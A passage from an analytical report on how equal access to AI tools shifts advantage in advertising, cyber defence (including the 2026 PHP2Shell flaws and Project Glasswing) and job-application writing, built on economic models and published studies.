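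Doron reports that cigarette sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban, and contrasts this with a fall of 1.6% a year between 1964 and 1970. But the fall is in consumption per person and the rise is in total sales, which grow with the population. The ban also ended a requirement, in force since 1968, that broadcasters air one anti-smoking message for every four cigarette advertisements. This had given campaigners free airtime worth about $50 million a year, and consumption per person fell by 2.6% a year while the messages ran. Low-tar cigarettes spread in the same period, and Doron suggests that people smoked more of them to get the same nicotine. Because these changes overlapped, the rise in sales can't show how the cigarette advertisements had affected smoking.

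Economists who tried to isolate their effect mostly found little. According to Johnson (1988) in *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy*, Hamilton concluded in the early 1970s that the ban had not significantly reduced total demand, and the 1999 study of the shift to print found the same. In *Tobacco Advertising*, Saffer and Chaloupka compared countries and estimated that comprehensive bans can cut consumption by 6.3%. They also expected a later American ban on outdoor advertising alone to have very little effect. These findings are consistent with each other if cigarette advertising enlarges the market a little and a partial ban only moves the advertising to other media.

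Researchers also disagree about profits. Eckard found that they rose significantly. Mitchell and Mulherin reached a similar conclusion from tobacco companies' share prices, but Lamdin later used the same method and found no gain. Researchers agree more widely that competition weakened. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, concluded that restricting advertising reduced competition, and *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to stay with their usual brand, although they became more sensitive to price. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* argues that weaker competition raised prices, which in turn reduced smoking.

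The ban would have hurt a new company most. Doron thinks it was extremely hard to enter the cigarette market without national advertising, so the ban gave the six firms almost lasting control. It may therefore have changed little among the six while protecting them all from new competitors.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

However, open access to advertising does not always help newcomers. The economist John Sutton explained why in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, which examines twenty food and drink markets in six countries. A sunk cost is money a company can't get back if it leaves the market.

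Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. When these are the only sunk costs, a bigger market has room for more companies. In a standard textbook model, the number that can survive is the square root of the ratio of the market's sales to the cost of entry. With sales of $100 million and an entry cost of $4 million, the market can support five companies, and if sales quadruple, it can support ten.

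Sutton called advertising an endogenous sunk cost because companies choose how much to spend on it. When a market grows, the same market share is worth more, so the leading companies spend more to win it. Newcomers have to spend on the same scale, so growth leads to larger advertising budgets instead of more companies.

The ratio form from the earlier sections gives a simple version of this, although Sutton's theory doesn't depend on it. Suppose N equal companies compete for a total profit of V, and advertising decides how they share it. Each gets V/N and chooses to spend rV(N − 1)/N² on advertising, where r is decisiveness. If r is greater than 1, they have something left over only when

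N < r / (r − 1)

The limit on the number of companies depends on how reliably advertising wins customers, r, and not on the size of the market, V. When r is 1.5, the limit is three. Two companies competing for $100 million would each spend $37.5 million on advertising and keep $12.5 million. If the prize grew to $1 billion, they would each spend $375 million and keep $125 million. In either market, if a third company entered, all three would have no money left to pay for their factories. When r is 1 or less, there is no such limit.

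Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of Sutton's theory. In markets where companies could not escalate their spending in this way, the minimum level of concentration was lower than elsewhere and fell faster as markets grew.

The theory suggests that if AI doubles what every company's advertising achieves but leaves r unchanged, the same number of companies will survive. If better targeting makes advertising more decisive and raises r from 1.25 to 1.5, the maximum number of companies falls from five to three. Making advertisements more cheaply reduces the fixed cost of entry, which makes room for newcomers mainly where advertising is not very decisive.

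Large companies can also use marketing to stay large. Pearce and Wu (2025), in *Market Concentration and Aggregate Productivity*, built a model in which companies market either because they are productive or because they are already big. After fitting it to data on prices and sales, they found that demand accounts for most of companies' growth and often does not match their productivity. Marketing by companies that are already big increases concentration and slows the spread of more productive rivals.

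### How little most advertising sells

Both Sutton's theory and the worry about AI assume that advertising changes what customers buy. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, measured that effect for 288 large American brands of packaged goods. Companies buy most television time in advance and in bulk, so the exact weeks and places their advertisements run are partly accidental. They used this accidental variation to separate the effect of advertising from its timing, and checked the results at the borders between television markets, as Spenkuch and Toniatti did for elections.

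The estimates are elasticities, the percentage change in sales from a 1% increase in advertising. The median was 0.014, which means that doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The mean was 0.023, while earlier surveys of published studies had put the average above 0.15.

At that rate, most of the spending loses money. If companies earn a margin of 30% of the retail price, the median brand's advertising in a given week returned 88% less than it cost, and only 12% of brands made a profit on it. Over the whole period, about a third of brands were better off than if they had not advertised. Among brands whose advertising had a positive effect, the median brand's weekly advertising would have to be more than five times as effective to break even.

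An arms race, in which each brand has to spend because its rivals do, doesn't explain these losses. Shapiro and colleagues held rivals' advertising constant in their calculations, and most of these brands would still have made more money by cutting their own spending. In an arms race, a company that cut its spending alone would be worse off. They suspect that managers overrate advertising, or fear for their careers if someone shows that it doesn't pay.

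The study also estimated how the leading competitor's advertising affected a brand's sales. In about four cases out of five, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In half of the remaining cases the competitor's advertising reduced the brand's sales, and in the other half it raised them, probably by drawing new customers to that kind of product. Whether advertising is combative or constructive seems to vary from one pair of brands to the next, even among supermarket products.

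These are established national brands that most shoppers already know. A new product may have much more to gain, as the breakfast cereals suggest.

### Who keeps the gain in an advertising auction

A tool that makes advertising more profitable may also make it more expensive. Online platforms sell much of their advertising space by auction. Suppose two shops bid for a click from someone searching for running shoes. At each shop, 5% of clicks lead to a sale. Shop A makes $40 on a sale and shop B makes $30, so a click is worth $2.00 to A and $1.50 to B. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Each shop does best to bid what the click is worth to it, since a lower bid could lose a profitable click and a higher one could win a click at a loss. A wins, pays $1.50 and makes $0.50.

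Now both shops get an AI tool that improves their sales pages, so that six clicks in a hundred lead to a sale. A click is worth $2.40 to A and $1.80 to B. A still wins and makes $0.60 per click, while the platform's income per click rises from $1.50 to $1.80. The click is worth 40 cents more to A than before, and 30 of those cents go to the platform.

| What the tool does | Worth to A | Worth to B | Winner's profit | Platform's income |
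|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Adds 20% for both | $2.40 | $1.80 | $0.60 | $1.80 |
| Adds 30 cents for both | $2.30 | $1.80 | $0.50 | $1.80 |
| Raises B to A's level | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Helps only A | $2.40 | $1.50 | $0.90 | $1.50 |

The fourth row could happen if A's pages were already as good as the tool can make them and B's were poor. The tool gives B an even chance of winning, but neither shop makes any money on the click. The platform gets the whole gain, plus A's old profit.

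A third shop that values a click at $2.10 and doesn't use the tool would have beaten A before, but it loses to A once the tool makes a click worth 20% more to the other two shops.

In real auctions, platforms sell several positions at once and consider how likely people are to click on each advertisement, but the basic result still holds, because a platform earns more whenever the leading bidders are more closely matched. Platforms therefore have a commercial reason to give everyone good tools, especially weaker advertisers.

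### What it costs to learn what works

Companies can improve their advertising only if they can tell which ads work, and that is hard. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on advertising. The typical experiment could only narrow the return on ad spending to a range more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company often could not tell a very good campaign from a bad one.

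An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign. It costs 14 cents for each person who sees it. The retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so a 25% return requires 35 cents of extra sales per person. But sales per person average $7 over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The strength of the evidence is

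t = √(N/2) × (0.35 / 75)

where N is the number of people who see the advertisement and also the number in an equal group who don't. A value of about 2 or more would usually count as evidence of an effect. With a million people in each group, t is 3.3. With 100,000 it is about 1, and the experiment would miss a healthy return about three times in four.

Suppose two such retailers have advertising budgets of $900,000 and $100,000. Showing the advertisement to a million people costs $140,000, which the smaller retailer can't afford. Even the larger one can't afford to test a finer question, such as whether the campaign returned 25% or only broke even. That test must detect a difference of 7 cents of sales instead of 35, so it needs 25 times as many people and costs $3.5 million. As in election campaigns, a test's results are also worth more to the side with more advertising to improve.

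Small companies have one advantage in testing. If a shop's average sales per person, and the variation in those sales, are a tenth of the retailer's, the same 35 cents is ten times as large relative to the variation, and 10,000 viewers, at a cost of $1,400, are enough to detect it. Lewis and Rao warn that their figures may not apply to small firms or new products. So the cost of testing matters most when a poorer company competes with a richer one for the same large market, and less when a small shop only wants to know whether its advertisements have any effect.

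Clicks are much cheaper to measure than sales. If 1% of viewers click, a company needs roughly 40,000 views of each version to detect one that gets 20% more clicks than another. At $5 per thousand views, testing fifty versions would cost about $10,000. But clicks can mislead. Lewis and Rao describe an eBay experiment which found that most people who clicked on advertisements for searches that included eBay's name would otherwise have reached the site through the ordinary results. For other searches, the best estimate was that eBay lost 68% of what it spent on advertisements, though the margin of error included a small profit.

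Advertising platforms can learn from all their customers' experiments at once. Lewis and Rao predicted that large platforms would use what they learned from big advertisers to advise small ones. Facebook's owner, Meta, has since built something like this. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained on how past advertisements had performed. Both a shop that could never afford a large experiment and its richer rivals can use text that draws on thousands of other companies' results.

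### What generative AI has changed so far

People tend to like AI advertisements when researchers ask them. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants chose between advertisements by language models and by human experts, and picked the human experts' only 40.9% of the time. They preferred the AI advertisements even when they correctly identified them as AI.

AI also does well in live tests of engagement. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that starts with advertisements written by people, uses a model to propose variations, and tests a selection on real users. In the main test of fifty advertisements, AI had refined all of the top six. The best of these got 45.1% more engagement than the best one written entirely by people. Luck usually contributes to the winning result in a large test, so the lasting advantage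 may be smaller.

The evidence is less encouraging for sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retail platform. In one, AI wrote the titles of the platform's Google Shopping advertisements. Sales, the share of visitors who bought something and the value of their baskets all fell slightly, but the changes could easily be due to chance. The researchers blame the model's lack of specialist training in online retail, which better models may since have overcome. Still, a gap between engagement and sales would not be surprising, because most television advertising sells little and many clicks on eBay's advertisements were worthless.

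The same work also covers disputed card payments. When a customer asks a bank to reverse a payment, the retailer can contest the claim with evidence such as proof of delivery. An AI agent that gathers the evidence and writes the letter raised the retailer's success rate by an estimated 15%. If customers also used AI to write better claims, some of that gain might disappear.

Evidence about which advertisers benefit is much thinner. AdLlama's trial covered 34,849 American advertisers over ten weeks in 2024, but it compared AdLlama with another language model trained on curated examples. The trial can therefore show which training method works better, but not whether AI helps a corner shop more than a national chain, or which of them is more likely to use the platform's tools.

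The nature of the work suggests that both could happen. Writing a clear description of a pair of shoes is a closed task, so a shop without a copywriter should gain more from AI than a chain with a marketing department. Choosing among hundreds of descriptions requires evidence about customers. The system that produced the 45.1% result can test only as many advertisements as the live experiment allows, and companies with data from past experiments can choose better candidates for it. As AI makes more good versions available, the traffic needed to test them becomes scarce, and the richer company can buy more of it.

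### Verdict

Equal access to better advertising tools mostly cancels out between established brands, because advertising has so little effect on their sales. If AI made one brand's advertisements 50% more effective than its rival's, the median elasticity implies that its sales would rise by only about 0.6%. Where companies bid for their audience at auction, the platform may collect much of any gain.

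The tools can help a newcomer with a little-known product compete on more equal terms, as the breakfast cereals and the cigarette ban suggest. Small online shops probably gain too, but this is an inference from the kind of work AI does best, and a trial that reported sales separately for small and large advertisers could overturn it. Equal access increases the richer company's advantage where advertising is highly decisive, or where companies must run expensive tests in the same market.

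## Cyber defence: when attackers and defenders get the same tool

Attackers and defenders often look for the same flaws in a program, attackers to exploit them and defenders to fix them. A tool that finds such flaws may therefore help both, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

Organisations compete with attackers and also with each other, because an attacker with limited time picks the easiest target. A firm is therefore safer if other firms are easier to attack. A tool could help defenders as a group and still leave the small ones further behind.

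People debating how AI affects cyber attackers and defenders usually ask whether it shifts the "offence-defence balance". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that the phrase can refer to how tempting an attack is, how much damage it does or how much effort it takes. The number of flaws an attacker can use and the number of days an organisation is open to attack are narrower measures that are easier to work with.

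### Why more searching can help either side

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their first example is a wall along a border. Half a wall gives almost no protection because attackers can walk around it, so building the whole wall gives much more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940.

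Their model of software works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D of them at random and corrects those. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows is, on average,

S = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side finds more than all of them. Security specialists call such flaws zero days, because the defender has had no time to prepare. With 100 flaws and equally good searchers, the results are:

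| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

A tool that doubles both sides' findings from 10 to 20 raises the attacker's stock from 9 to 16. Doubling them from 45 to 90 cuts the stock from about 25 to 9. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The two sides' efforts are equal in every row, so under the ratio form, the stock would not change.

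They give four conditions that together guarantee it:

- A defender who fully covers one point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap somewhere.
- The attack fails overall if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it gets through anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors interfere with each other and no ship can surround itself completely with them. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. More investment by both sides then favours the attacker at every level of investment.

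Software could meet all four conditions, but only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Defenders also gain if both sides tend to find the same flaws. If both found the same 50, the attacker would have none left to exploit, instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might search more similarly than people do, which would help the defender even at low levels of investment.

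The model also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender can fix only ten, the attacker still has nine left when each side finds ten, but 81 when a better tool lets each side find 90. A shortage of people to write and install fixes is enough to move the result towards 81 instead of towards the bottom of the table.

### Which step the tool speeds up

Suppose a software flaw becomes public and a patch that fixes it comes out the same day. Attackers need 30 days to prepare an attack. A large firm that installs the patch in 10 days is never exposed, while a small firm that takes 40 days is exposed for 10.

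| What changes | Attack ready | Large firm patched | Small firm patched | Large firm exposed | Small firm exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | day 30 | day 10 | day 40 | 0 days | 10 days |
| Every step takes half as long | day 15 | day 5 | day 20 | 0 days | 5 days |
| Only the attack gets faster | day 2 | day 10 | day 40 | 8 days | 38 days |
| Attack on day 2, patching takes half as long | day 2 | day 5 | day 20 | 3 days | 18 days |

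If the tool speeds up everything equally, the small firm gains and the large one loses nothing. If it speeds up only the attack, both are worse off, and the gap between them grows from 10 days to 30. The gap can't exceed 30 days, because once the attack is ready before either firm has patched, the gap equals the difference between their patching times. After that, only faster patching narrows it.

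Knowing which step a security tool speeds up helps in judging it. Making a patch and installing it are separate steps, and installing it is often slower. Somebody has to know which machines run the program, check that the new version doesn't break anything, and perhaps switch off a service that customers are using.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A large share of the world's websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger run their own code on someone else's server. The press named the flaws PHP2Shell.

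The delay before the fix came mostly from the difficulty of agreeing on a repair, not from finding the flaws. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking third-party PHP extensions. The security team decided by consensus, and few people understood that part of the code, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is changing its processes so that a majority can decide.

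In 2026 the foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that audits widely used software. On 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif, working under that programme, reported a serious attack with the same cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security firm Wiz found another route to it later in the month. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this kind of overlap would help defenders, but it helps only after the fix is out. During the 71 days between the August reports and the October release, it was bad for defenders, because an attacker with similar tools could have found the flaw as easily as the three groups of researchers had.

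Details of the flaws began to leak on 20 October, two days before the planned release. Daniel Scherzer, one of the developers, pushed the fixes at 6:30 the next morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, so even a firm that installed the patch within an hour of its release would have been exposed for four days.

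Kelly (2026), in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, reported that security agencies told organisations to patch immediately or take their systems offline. Some European governments took servers offline, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (see Irei (2026), *PHP2Shell postmortem*), so defenders caused these outages themselves.

The attacks did far less harm than feared. Arghire describes "mass activity" soon after the patches came out, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of successful attacks by late October. Both can be right if many attackers tried and few succeeded. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote around 26 October that he had seen successful attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of real breaches. He partly credited luck, because the flaws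 were very hard to exploit and none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work.

Irei asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known breaches doesn't answer the question, since quick patching would also have kept the number low, and careful thieves avoid detection. The hurry did create extra work. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by an incomplete October fix, so everyone who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

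### Who has to read the reports

Small, often unpaid teams maintain many widely used open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. AI has made it easy to send these teams reports of possible flaws. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) counts 15 flaws that the team published between 1 July and mid-October, and 106 reports that it closed because they described no vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or could not be reproduced. The team closed about seven such reports for every flaw it published, and still had a backlog.

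The team needs as long to rule out a false report written by a chatbot as to confirm a real flaw. It also uses AI to check whether a reported attack works and to group reports that share a cause, but a person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. So AI has greatly reduced the work of sending a report but has reduced the work of answering one much less. Daubois asks that people who use AI reproduce the problem themselves before reporting it, which moves some of the work back to them.

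New staff have helped to defend PHP, a programming language that a large part of the web depends on. Daubois joined the PHP Foundation in July, and Scherzer joined in September to work on reports that reveal weaknesses but no vulnerability. Barron (2026) explains in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that Scherzer's job is short-term and that a grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open source security, pays for it.

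### Giving defenders the tool first

If equal access favours attackers for a while, one remedy is to give defenders better access. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Introduces Project Glasswing to Identify and Eliminate Security Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists the launch partners, which were the nonprofit Linux Foundation and very large companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

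A head start can greatly reduce defenders' exposure. Suppose defenders find a flaw on day 0, the maintainers take 71 days to write the patch, as PHP's developers did after the August reports, and the two firms then take their usual 10 and 40 days to install it. If attackers get the same tool on day 0 and have an attack ready on day 2, the large firm is exposed for 79 days and the small one for 109. If defenders get the tool 60 days before attackers, those figures fall to 19 and 49. A 79-day head start protects the large firm completely but leaves the small one exposed for 30 days.

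A head start therefore cuts both firms' exposure by the same number of days until the large firm is safe. The gap between them starts to close only after that. The head start also depends on secrecy, and even an unannounced patch can leak, as the PHP fix did.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks, and that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Outside counts support the second claim. By June, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In November, the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's list, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*,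 2026). Since September, the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

The count of 217 fixes is probably too low. Large partners can fix their own products without telling anyone, and VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. But even several times as many fixes would be a small part of the 37,966. Also, some findings are not new or not vulnerabilities. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

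Attackers seem to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Either most of them are hard to exploit or attackers had easier ways in. Either way, the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, although someone with a good enough model could search the public part of the list for flaws worth exploiting.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, called it "fishy" that so few of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. If he is right about the model, early access gave partners a smaller head start than the publicity implied, because attackers could get similar results from models already on sale.

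How Anthropic chooses partners matters for the second contest. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That rule is sensible for a tool that could do harm if stolen, but it shuts out the organisations with the weakest security, which need the most help. In October Anthropic merged the project with another scheme into three tiers of access. The people interviewed in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still thought fixing bugs was the bottleneck.

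PHP's developers got access to Mythos, but Daubois writes that this came mostly through connections made at Alpha-Omega. OpenAI also admitted them to the most restricted tier of its programme for defenders. A project with one unpaid maintainer and no foundation behind it has no such connections.

Early access for a few large software makers can still protect small organisations and millions of people who never use the tool, provided that they install the updates. A corner shop whose website runs on PHP gets the same patch as a bank, and Microsoft's customers get Microsoft's fixes.

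### Why small organisations protect themselves less

In 2011 the security analyst Wendy Nather described a "security poverty line", below which an organisation cannot protect itself effectively. The World Economic Forum's survey for 2025, which covered 409 respondents in 57 countries, suggests that the line matters more than it used to. About 35% of small organisations considered their cyber resilience inadequate, seven times the share in 2022, while the share among large organisations had nearly halved. These are self-assessments, and some firms may rate themselves lower because they have learned more about the danger, but growing awareness alone would not explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

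A standard economic model shows why a small firm may stay below the line even when it makes no mistake. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm spends on protection until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of formulas linking spending to risk, the best amount is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains this result, and mathematicians have since extended it to many more formulas. For some others, the best amount can be close to the whole expected loss.

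Suppose a large firm and a small firm each have a 20% chance of a break-in this year if they spend nothing on security. A break-in would cost the large firm $10 million and the small one $200,000, so their expected losses are $2 million and $40,000. The most they should spend is about $736,000 and $14,700, and the small firm's limit would not pay for one full-time specialist.

How much less than the limit they should spend depends on the formula. One of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb considered makes the chance of a break-in

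v / (1 + z / 20,000)

where v is the chance without any protection and z is spending in dollars. The first $20,000 halves the risk, and $40,000 cuts it to a third. The large firm does best to spend $180,000, which brings its risk down to 2%. The small one does best to spend about $8,300 and live with a risk of 14%.

Suppose everyone gets AI, and it makes attackers twice as likely to get into an unprotected firm and each dollar of protection twice as effective.

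| What changes | Large firm spends | Large firm's risk | Small firm spends | Small firm's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $180,000 | 2% | $8,300 | 14% |
| Attackers and defenders both improve | $190,000 | 2% | $18,300 | 14% |
| Only attackers improve | $263,000 | 2.8% | $20,000 | 20% |

In the second row, each firm pays $10,000 more to keep its risk exactly where it was. The large firm will hardly notice, but the small firm's bill more than doubles. A small firm that can't afford the increase ends up with a risk well above 14%. These figures assume that firms can buy any amount of protection. An entry cost, such as a minimum contract for a security service, would make some protection unaffordable for the small firm.

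Gordon and Loeb showed that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it may cost more than the losses this would prevent. A small firm with old, badly maintained systems may do best to spend almost nothing on protecting them.

### Firms that attackers used to ignore

Many small organisations have relied on being too small to be worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. It notes that defenders eventually gain the advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model only if companies invest in defence. If only the attacker invests, the attacker gains, even where investment by both sides would eventually favour the defender.

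Cheaper attacks also make small firms worth attacking, while large firms remain just as attractive. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs $5,000 and has a 14% chance of bringing in $20,000. It brings in $2,800 on average, so it loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack is profitable. An attack with a 2% chance of stealing $1 million from a large firm brings in $20,000 on average, so it is profitable at either price.

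A tool that lets attackers try more targets also weakens the protection a firm gets from having worse-defended neighbours. An attacker who can deal with only ten firms out of a hundred will choose the ten easiest, so the fiftieth easiest is safe whatever its security is like. When the attacker can try all hundred, a firm's rank no longer matters, and it needs defences that work.

After the PHP release, the organisations slowest to update faced the most work. Arghire found that many servers were running outdated versions of the language. Deniz (2026) explains in *php2shell* that the developers published complete updates only for the four newest versions. For three older ones, they released minimal corrections as source code, which an administrator has to build and install. Sanabria notes that PHP also runs inside office equipment such as routers and storage devices, whose owners may not know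 it is there. He thought the risk was low for devices that are not open to the internet.

Deniz, who was responsible for more than 300 websites, secured them all within 24 hours. He credits a tool he develops, which saved him time because it already listed his sites and the version each one used, and could update them automatically. He is advertising the tool, so his account may be exaggerated, but nothing in it requires a better AI model than his neighbours had.

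### The weakest part and the best effort

A firm's security depends partly on other people's, in ways that vary by system. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. In the first, safety depends on everyone's combined effort. In the second, the weakest link, it depends on whoever makes the least effort, just as a flood wall protects only up to the height of its lowest section. In the third, the best shot, it depends on whoever makes the most effort.

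Finding a flaw in PHP is close to a best-shot problem, because one good researcher is enough and everybody else can use the result. Giving the strongest tools to a few capable defenders works best for problems like this. But people are also tempted to leave such work to others, which economists call free riding. The foundation complains that companies whose business runs on PHP do this, and *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports its appeal to them to pay for security work.

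Installing the patch is closer to a weakest-link problem, at least for organisations that share data. Suppose that the large firm from the earlier example, with its 2% risk, gives customer records to one small supplier with a 14% risk, and that a break-in at either would expose them. The records then have about a 16% risk of exposure. Spending another $100,000 on the large firm's own systems would hardly change that figure. The firm would protect its own records better by paying to improve the supplier's security.

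Shared services are the usual way to do this. It would take eleven small firms, each spending the full $14,700, to pay for one specialist at $150,000. A hosting company that looks after thousands of websites can employ several specialists and spread the cost, as the debt buyer spreads the cost of its software over 100,000 lawsuits. When the provider installs an update for everyone, the small firm's 40 days no longer matter either.

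Relying on a provider has its own risk, because a mistake by the provider exposes all its customers at once. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was confident enough in its protection against the PHP flaws to invite the public to try to get past it, and Deniz reports that somebody did. The filters may have given Cloudflare's customers some time, but the customers still had to update their software.

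### Verdict

Equal access to AI gave attackers an advantage over defenders in 2026, because finding flaws got much faster and fixing them did not. The tool narrows the gap when a small gang attacks a large company and widens it when a well-equipped gang attacks a small company. The evidence for this is mostly about exposure. Known damage has been slight, though the PHP flaws might have done much more had they been easier to exploit. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the advantage should pass to defenders if maintainers get enough people and tools to clear the backlog of unfixed flaws, because a program has a limited number of flaws.

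Equal access widens the gap between well-funded and poorly funded defenders wherever each organisation has to install its own updates. The small firm is slower, pays proportionally more to stay as safe as it was, and becomes worth attacking for the first time. The richer side loses this advantage where someone else installs the updates, as when a phone updates itself overnight. Data on how fast small organisations patched in October would be the best test of this conclusion, and the account of Deniz's 300 websites comes from only one person.

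## Written appeals when everyone can write well

A letter can lose its effect once readers learn that anyone could have produced it, unlike a software flaw, which works the same way whoever finds it. When job applicants compete for an employer's trust, or citizens and companies compete for an official's, the reader can respond to a new writing tool by giving letters less weight. The advantage then goes to whoever does best on what the reader looks at next.

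### What a good letter tells the reader

A letter can help its writer by stating useful facts, for example that an applicant has already built three similar websites. It can also help by showing effort, which is informative when a good letter is harder for some people to write than for others. The economist Michael Spence described this second use, called signalling, in 1973.

Suppose 100 people apply for a programming job and 50 of them could do it well. A good programmer needs five minutes to write a letter tailored to the job post. The others need half an hour, because they first have to work out what the post is asking for. If every applicant would spend at most about ten minutes to improve their chance of being hired, only the good programmers will write a tailored letter. An employer who picks from those letters always gets a good programmer.

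Now everybody gets a chatbot that writes a tailored letter in seconds. The employer receives 100 tailored letters and, choosing at random, gets a good programmer half the time. A good programmer's chance of the job falls from one in fifty to one in a hundred, and everyone else's rises from zero to one in a hundred. The tool levels the contest only if the employer chooses at random. A sensible employer will choose on some other basis, such as past reviews, a friend's recommendation or the lowest price.

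Letters can still be useful when applicants have AI. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a model that applicants' access to AI can raise or lower the number of mistakes an evaluator makes. The published version explains that the result depends on whether the tool improves experts' applications more than non-experts'. If it does, the gap between good and bad letters grows and the reader learns more from them.

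Readers who don't adjust to AI-assisted writing can make worse decisions. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* estimates that if loan applicants used ChatGPT and lenders kept judging applications as before, the share of bad loans approved by mistake would more than double, rising by 8.31 percentage points. The harm is smaller when lenders take ChatGPT use into account.

### Cover letters before and after AI

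Job applications provide the best measurements of how readers adjust. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period, and in April 2023 the website added its own button that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile.

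Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they engaged with the particular job. A proposal got no credit for tailoring if the worker had pasted nearly the same text elsewhere. The table's figures for letters after ChatGPT cover jobs posted from late March 2024 onward.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
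| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a clearly better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Does a better proposal predict a job finished with five stars? | Yes | No |

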